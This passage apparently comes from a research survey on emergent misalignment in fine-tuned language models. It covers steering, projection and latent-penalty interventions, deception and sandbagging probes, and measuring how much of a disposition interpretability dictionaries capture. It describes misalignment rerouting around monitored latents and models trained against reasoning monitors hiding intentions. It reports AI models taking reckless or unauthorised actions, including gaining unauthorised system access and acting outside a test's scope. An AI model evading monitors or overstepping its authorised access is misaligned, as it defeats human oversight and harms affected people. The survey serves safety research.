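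Changing the training prompts can reduce misalignment without access to activations. Drake and Eberstadt used inoculation, in which the training prompt presents the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise the user requested. Misalignment fell from 4.75% to 0.0%. The share of the model's coherent code that was insecure also fell, from 28% to 10%, so the method weakened the trained behaviour too.

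#### Steering towards and away from a trait

Subtracting a harmful direction during training, rather than projecting it out, can increase misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt did this while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, the misalignment rate rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. The rate increased with all three random seeds, whereas steering along random directions produced rates between 15.5% and 19.4%.

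Drake and Eberstadt's explanation is that training compensates for the subtraction. As a one-dimensional example, suppose the training data are easiest to fit when later layers receive a component of 2 along the harmful direction, and the original model supplies 0.

- With no intervention, the model learns to supply 2.
- If the researcher subtracts 2 during training, the model must learn to supply 4 to compensate. When the subtraction stops, it is more misaligned than it would otherwise have been.
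- If the researcher adds 2 during training, the later layers already receive what they need, and the model has no reason to change. When the addition stops, the component is back at 0.
- If the researcher projects the direction out, later layers receive 0 whatever the model supplies. Training gives the model no reason to raise the component, but the model must fit the data in some other way or fail to fit them.

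In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed adding the harmful direction, a method they called preventative steering. They extracted directions for traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination, added them during fine-tuning and stopped adding them afterwards.

Drake and Eberstadt also think the outcome depends on the training data. They argue that removing a direction works when a model uses the persona as a shortcut for a task such as writing insecure code, but can backfire when the training answers are openly harmful. Their results cannot separate the effect of the data from the effect of the method, because they projected the direction out during training on code but subtracted it during training on medical advice. Nadaf's projection prevented misalignment from openly harmful advice, which suggests the choice between projection and subtraction matters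 too.

#### Blocking the gradient

Removing the subspace from the weight updates can have a different effect from removing it from the activations. When Nadaf projected the same subspace out of the gradient, so that the matrices writing to the residual stream could not change along it, misalignment was 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without the restriction.

A matrix W that reads h and writes Wh can change its output in two ways during training:

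Δ(Wh) ≈ ΔW h + W Δh

Restricting the gradient blocks only the first term, because earlier layers can still change h so that the original weights write more into the forbidden subspace. Projecting the subspace out of the activations blocks both terms.

Nadaf had more success restricting the weights that harmful fine-tunes had changed, but this only reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 22.6% to 20.9%. The model also lost much of its ability to portray a competent bad character on request.

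#### Stopping earlier

Sometimes no removal is necessary. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models. The models generally learned their narrow task before they became misaligned, so in most cases stopping training early avoided the misalignment while keeping more than 90% of the task performance. When a company's interface doesn't give access to intermediate versions of the model, an alternative is to lower the learning rate, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment with little loss of task performance.

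### Side effects on refusal

Researchers often check that an intervention preserves general ability, but that check can miss changes in other dispositions. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested Chen's method on three models. They fine-tuned each model on data that encouraged hallucination while adding the hallucination direction. They then measured how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark. Before steering, all three models scored above 96% for hallucination.

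| Model | Hallucination with strongest steering | Harmful compliance without steering | With strongest steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

Steering changed refusal far more than it changed hallucination, possibly because the hallucination direction overlaps with refusal. But fine-tuning on the hallucination data had apparently weakened refusal, since compliance was only 8% to 48% after similar training on sycophancy data. Steering could therefore have improved refusal just by weakening the effects of the fine-tuning overall.

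Such side effects aren't always helpful. Steering with the sycophancy direction raised Llama's compliance on HarmBench from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance on another safety test fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Scores on a general knowledge test moved by at most 2.1 percentage points in any series of steering strengths, so a developer who checked only ability would have missed these side effects. Tang and colleagues ran each condition once, so the small changes from sycophancy steering are uncertain, but chance is a much less likely explanation for the large changes in the table.

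### Where the misalignment goes

A model under pressure to fit harmful data may find another way to represent what the researcher has blocked. The best evidence comes from Ustaomeroglu and Qu, who penalised 20 latents at layer 20 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For each latent k whose activation normally rises with misalignment, they added to the training loss

λ max(0, zₖ − zₖ⁰)²

where zₖ is its current strength, zₖ⁰ is its strength in the original model on the same text, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Latents that normally fall had the reverse penalty. The model could therefore use these latents as much as before, but not in a more misaligned way.

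After one pass through a set of bad financial advice, misalignment fell from 40% to 21% with a moderate penalty and to 2.8% with a very strong one, which also made 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers above layer 20 reduced misalignment from 38% to 3% with almost no loss of coherence. Unlike Nadaf's model, these models still learned to give bad financial advice. Broad harm can therefore be reduced without removing narrow harm, even though Nadaf's projection removed both.

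Misalignment dropped sharply only when Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised about 13 latents. Penalising 13 rather than 10 made a large difference, but penalising only the three additional latents did little. The latents may partly substitute for one another, so that the penalty works only when few substitutes are left. That would explain the results better than a single latent controlling the behaviour.

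When training continued for a second pass, misalignment returned to about 32% in a model with a moderately strong penalty, although the 20 latents stayed suppressed. Ustaomeroglu and Qu looked for the new route in three ways:

1. They froze all the layers above layer 20. Misalignment still returned, so the later layers did not need to change.
2. They replaced the layer-20 activation of each newly generated token with the original model's. Misalignment disappeared, so the harmful signal was still passing through layer 20.
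3. They repeated their search for latents and found 20 more at the same layer that could cause or repair misalignment, though with only about 60% of the original latents' effect on average.

The model had apparently moved the signal into directions that the penalty did not cover. A simple calculation suggests why this took longer. Suppose later layers respond to the direction g, and the penalty blocks a direction u whose cosine with g is 0.8. The part of g perpendicular to u has length 0.6, so the model can still produce the same effect by moving about 1.67 times as far (1/0.6) in that perpendicular direction. At a cosine of 0.99, it would have to move about seven times as far. Blocking a direction that is close but not identical to g slows the learning of misalignment but doesn't prevent it.

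Nadaf reports that Chen and colleagues had the same problem with a different penalty. When they penalised a trait's direction during training, the model represented the trait along other directions. Nadaf's projection kept working through a second pass, perhaps because the model had no easy way around it, but the result would look the same if the model had never learned to give bad advice.

Africa and Irving describe the general form of this worry in their agenda for Resolution. They hope that about a thousand dimensions describe how a model's behaviours are linked. Even if that is true, choosing the right point in those dimensions might just push bad behaviour into another thousand, since a model with trillions of weights has plenty of room for it. They also raise the possibility that some of a model's goal-directed behaviour does not depend on its persona, in which case controlling the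 persona would not affect that behaviour.

The penalty experiments support part of this worry. Misalignment moved to other latents at the same layer, but these were weaker. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised a larger set of 100 latents that included new ones, misalignment stayed lower throughout longer training, which is some evidence that the alternatives are limited. But they tested only a few passes through small datasets, and nobody knows whether repeating the search would eventually exhaust the alternatives or keep finding more.

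Africa and Irving recommend "gentle measurement", which means keeping training pressure off the signals developers use to monitor a model. They cite research in which a model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. Training against latents carries the same risk. In the model whose misalignment returned to 32%, the penalty stayed close to zero, so a developer watching only those 20 latents would have concluded that the intervention was still working.

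## How much of a disposition has been found

The 20 latents that Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised evidently covered only part of the disposition, but it is hard to say what part. Coverage, the share of a disposition's forms that a set of directions or latents accounts for, needs a denominator, and researchers could use any of three:

- the latents for the disposition in one dictionary;
- the items on a list of known harms;
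- the model's behaviour on kinds of harm that played no part in finding the directions or latents.

### Counting latents

Suppose a medium-sized dictionary has four latents for a disposition to deceive, and a larger dictionary has the same four plus eight more. A developer who removes the four latents could report complete coverage using the medium-sized dictionary but only one-third coverage using the larger one, although the model and the intervention are the same.

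Latents from a real model split on a similar scale. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven.

Even two dictionaries of the same size can have completely different latents. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for a model with a single direction v. One dictionary can represent v with two latents, each 80 degrees away from it on opposite sides, so their sideways parts cancel. Another dictionary can do the same with a different sideways direction. Both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but each latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.17 with v and 0.03 with the latents in the other dictionary.

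Zeroing one of the two latents removes half of the component along v and leaves an unrelated component 2.8 times as large as the original activation, so removing half the latents can be quite different from removing half the disposition. The proof shows that such dictionaries exist, but not that training produces them. A penalty on the strength of latents would favour a single latent along v.

Parts of a dictionary may be more stable than this. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions* reports that larger dictionaries recovered a growing set of stable features in two embedding models, which turn text into vectors. These features would make a better denominator, but as long as the set keeps growing, the number still missing is unknown.

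### Concepts without a latent

A dictionary may have no latent for some forms of a disposition. Templeton and colleagues looked for such gaps by giving Claude 3 Sonnet prompts that named a concept, such as a physicist or a city. They took the five most active latents on the last token and had the model describe what each responds to. A person then judged whether any description specifically matched the concept. Claude could list every London borough, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a latent in the largest dictionary.

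Some concepts seem to lack a latent mainly because they are rare. Templeton and colleagues compared how often the words for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods occurred in the training text with whether each had a latent. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of live latents (those that fired at least once in a sample of 10 million tokens).

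| Dictionary size | Share of latents that never fired | Live latents | Frequency that gives an even chance of a latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | about 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | about 1 in 3 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | about 1 in 12 million tokens |

By this rule, a dictionary would need about a billion live latents to represent a form of deception that occurs once in a billion tokens. The estimate is rough, because Templeton and colleagues tested concepts that a single word can name, and most forms of deception can't be named that way. The dictionaries' training text also closely resembled Claude's, so the experiment can't show whether the threshold depends on how often a concept occurs in the dictionaries' text or in Claude's. If it depends on the dictionaries' text, adding more examples of harmful behaviour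 to that text would help.

A dictionary can capture a concept even when no single latent represents it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A rare form of deception could likewise activate one latent for secrecy and another for accounting. Zeroing both might stop the deception, but it would also affect honest text about secrets or accounts. Leask and colleagues found that adding latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones improved reconstruction, which shows that the smaller ones do lack some information.

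### What the dictionary fails to reconstruct

The reconstructions of Templeton and colleagues explained at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, which leaves up to 35% outside the dictionary. Later work measured how this remainder shrinks with size. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted to dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B:

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 N^(−0.317)

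where N is the number of latents. The formula gives 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. It also implies that almost 19% would remain however large the dictionary became, though this is an extrapolation beyond the sizes tested.

The part of an activation that a dictionary fails to reconstruct is more than noise. Engels and colleagues could predict its squared length from the original activation with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger dictionaries also tended to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones. If a disposition appears mainly on those tokens, a moderately larger dictionary may not reveal it.

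The size of the unexplained remainder doesn't show how much it matters for behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) split the vectors for various concepts into two parts. One part came from directions that strongly affect the words a model produces, and it had only 6% to 7% of a typical vector's variance. When they swapped this part for another concept's, that concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped everything else. An unexplained share of 22% could therefore contain most of a disposition or none of it.

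A dictionary can also explain much of the variance in activations with very few correct latents. Korznikov and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. Two common types of dictionary explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them frequent ones. Other types recovered up to 43% of the directions.

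Board games allow a similar check on a trained network, because the rules define what there is to find. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on a model trained to predict chess moves. The researchers scored how well individual latents could classify each property of the board. The best dictionaries scored 0.48, compared with 0.98 for linear probes on the same model and 0.11 for dictionaries trained on a network with random weights. The probes' score shows that the model represented the board, and the dictionaries captured only part of that representation.

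To test whether a dictionary captures a harmful disposition, researchers could replace a misaligned model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measure the misalignment rate. Any large error can disrupt a model, so they would also need to measure the rate with random errors of the same size as the reconstruction errors. If the reconstructions reduced misalignment much more than the random errors did, while the answers stayed equally coherent, the dictionary would be missing something that the misalignment depends on.

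### Latents that a search never tests

A search can also miss latents that are in the dictionary. OpenAI's two searches in GPT-4o each tested only 1,000 latents, or 0.05% of the dictionary. The first covered only latents whose activity had risen, so it could not find the assistant persona latent. Neither search would find a latent whose activity stayed the same while later layers began to respond to it differently.

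The cutoff of 1,000 also looks too low. Three of the ten latents that best repaired misaligned models ranked 505th, 860th and 950th by size of fall. Since effective latents appeared near the end of the list, there are probably more beyond it.

Ranking latents by their average change favours those that respond to many prompts. A latent that rises by 10 on one prompt in a thousand has an average change of 0.01, so it ranks below a latent that rises by 0.1 on every prompt. The prompts must also trigger the latent in the first place. If a latent matters in 1% of situations, and the 44 test prompts were a random sample of situations, the chance that any of them would activate it is

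1 − 0.99⁴⁴ = 36%

Steering every latent at the same strength also misses those that need stronger steering, because they look inactive. All these problems make the number of latents found smaller than the number in the dictionary, which was already an unreliable denominator.

### Lists of known harms

A fixed list of harms does not change with the dictionary, so it allows a fair comparison between methods. But the measured coverage still depends on how people divide the harms. A probe that detects three of four harms has 75% coverage. If someone splits the harm it misses into five narrower ones, its coverage falls to 38%.

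A probe can have a good average score across types of deception and still fail completely on some of them. The generic deception probe that Natarajan and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.98 when the model had explicit instructions to lie in a game, but 0.37, which is worse than guessing, when the model lied under pressure about facts it knew. Matching a probe to each type of deception helped, but that requires having a list of types first.

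Researchers can also easily overstate how much of a list their directions cover if they used the same list to find those directions, since a probe trained on all the items together may just combine separate detectors.

### Leaving out one kind of harm

A better test is to fit the directions on some kinds of harm and evaluate them on another. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) applies this idea to classifiers for malicious prompts. It trains a classifier on all but one dataset, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. It also compares this method with leaving out an entire category of attack. Leaving out a category measures coverage better, because when only one dataset is left out, the training data may still include another of the same kind.

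Researchers must then decide what counts as a kind. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) distinguishes new scenarios, subject domains and task formats from new mechanisms. Lying under pressure and lying on instruction have different mechanisms, and a fix for one may not work on the other. The paper's held-out tests keep the mechanism the same because they are meant to measure whether a particular fix generalises. To measure how much of deception a direction covers, researchers should hold out whole mechanisms.

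The full test could work as follows:

1. Collect several kinds of harm, with harmful and harmless examples of each.
2. Leave out one kind, along with any training examples that overlap with it. Domingues and colleagues removed overlapping test questions from EMERGE for the same reason.
3. Fit directions on k of the remaining kinds. Keep the total number of examples constant, so that any improvement comes from variety and not from more data.
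4. Choose the layer, the detection threshold and the steering strength using only the training kinds.
5. Measure how well the directions detect the missing kind, and how much of it disappears when they are projected out.
6. Repeat this for every missing kind and many choices of training kinds, then plot the average result against k.

Results can vary a great deal depending on which kind of harm is left out of training. *Latent Undertow* (2026) trained several types of probe on 28 datasets at a time and tested each on a 29th. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.25 to 0.30 across the held-out datasets, compared with about 0.01 when the training and test examples came from the same datasets. With ten kinds of harm and a standard deviation of 0.25, the average would have a standard error of about 0.08. Researchers should therefore report the result for each kind, not just the average.

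The same experiment shows why every kind needs harmless examples. Only 7 of the 29 datasets contained both harmful and harmless examples, so AUROC was undefined for the other 22.

The score should also be compared with the highest score a probe could achieve. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) compares a deception probe on three unfamiliar tests with probes trained directly on those tests, using only 100 dimensions of the activations. Two tests involve insider trading, and the third involves sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on an evaluation.

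| Test | Transferred probe | Probe trained on the test's own data | Share of possible gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider trading, confirmation | 0.874 | 0.936 | 86% |
| Insider trading, report | 0.706 | 0.950 | 46% |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.869 | 29% |

The last column is (transferred AUROC − 0.5) / (direct AUROC − 0.5). The activations contained enough information to detect sandbagging fairly well, but the transferred probe used the wrong direction. Without the direct AUROC for comparison, the transferred AUROC of 0.606 might suggest that the model barely represents this kind of deception.

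### A test on harmful requests

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, came close to this test by removing individual weights instead of directions. They scored each weight W by

W × ∂L/∂W

where L is the model's error in predicting a harmful response. A negative score means that setting the weight to zero should make the harmful response less likely. They removed the weights with the most negative scores, except for those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. The total was about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights.

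To test whether different harms share these weights, Orgad and colleagues chose which weights to remove using one category of harm, such as malware, then tested the model on another, such as privacy violations. They left out requests that belonged to both, such as one for malware that steals personal data. For almost every pair of categories, removing the weights made answers in the second category substantially less harmful, even with refusal disabled and the start of a harmful answer already written.

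This is good evidence that the categories share a causal component. But each experiment used only one training category, so it provides only the first point on the curve. The experiments also measured whether a model can comply with harmful requests, while emergent misalignment involves harm nobody requested. When Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal, the edited models often wrote incoherent text when they answered harmful requests, so the lower scores partly reflect a failure to write anything usable on these topics.

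Orgad and colleagues also extended the method to emergent misalignment. Removing weights before harmful fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment while the model still learned the narrow behaviour. In most cases, removing weights chosen using one fine-tuning dataset also reduced misalignment from another.

### Reading the curve

The shared-part model predicts what the curve should look like. Suppose the directions for all kinds of harm have a pairwise cosine of ρ because of one common part. From the formula in the previous section, the share of a new kind's squared length that lies within the span of k known directions is

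kρ² / (1 − ρ + kρ)

| Pairwise cosine ρ | 1 kind | 4 kinds | 16 kinds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 64% | 75% | 79% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 40% | 47% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 3% | 6% | 10% |

A curve that starts high and stays flat would mean that one kind of harm is almost enough to find what the others have in common. A low, flat curve means either that the kinds share very little or that the method can't find what they share, and testing a different method would help to tell which. A curve that rises and then levels off suggests a common part that becomes clearer with more variety. The height at which it levels off shows how much of a new kind the common part accounts for.

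A rising curve can also appear when no part is common to all kinds of harm. Suppose ten kinds of harm form five pairs, and a direction for one kind works on no other kind except its partner. If researchers leave out one kind and train on k of the other nine, chosen at random, the training data will include its partner with probability k/9. The average score then rises linearly with k, even though every success depends on the partner being included. Plotting each left-out kind separately would reveal this, because its score would jump when its partner was added and hardly change otherwise.

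Detection and removal may give different curves, so a good curve for one is not evidence of coverage for the other.

### Harms nobody has listed

A method that succeeds on all ten missing kinds of harm could still fail on many new ones. If the ten are a random sample of all kinds, the failure rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. With 30 successes out of 30, the limit would be about 10%.

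However, known harms are not a random sample, because people list harms that they have seen or can easily imagine. They also often create examples of these harms with similar prompts. A harm that nobody has listed probably differs more from the listed harms than they differ from each other. A model might also behave well whenever it detects a test, in which case researchers would have no examples of the harmful behaviour to leave out.

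Orgad and colleagues found that harmful and ordinary abilities were easier to separate in models that had been through safety training. One Mistral model without explicit safety training showed no such separation once refusal was disabled. If safety training gives known harms their common mechanism, harms that developers left out of that training may not share it.

### Coverage in published audits

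Developers now use latents in safety assessments of released models. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with sparse autoencoders, among other interpretability methods. According to the summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic also trained a dictionary on one layer of Claude Mythos Preview, about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its latents included ones for strategic manipulation, avoiding suspicion and guilt over wrongdoing. A one-layer dictionary is useful for investigating a suspicious action, but it has all the gaps described above.

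Interpretability can also add information about behaviour that testers have already found. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its internal states indicated awareness that these actions were transgressive. This helps explain the known cases, but it isn't an estimate of how many other forms of recklessness the model has.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes the assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which an investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that an internal state was connected to a specific choice the model made. For awareness of being tested, 43% of transcripts reached this level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. These are percentages of audit transcripts, so they don't measure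 how much of the disposition Anthropic has found. cheema also objects that the assessment gives little information about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

No system card or audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to state what share of a disposition its latents cover. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) addresses unknown misalignment more broadly. It concludes that severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to exist undetected, based on evidence that includes experience with earlier models, how Anthropic trained the current ones, and its alignment tests. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, the report claims that the expected harm is low, but it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

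Researchers can state much more clearly how much they have covered when they search past behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The scan found three incidents but missed a fourth because it left out the set of transcripts that contained it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A filter selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The wider search still covered only situations the models had already been in.

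Outside tests can cover new situations. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual safeguards against misuse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and that these affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk that misalignment will cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests.
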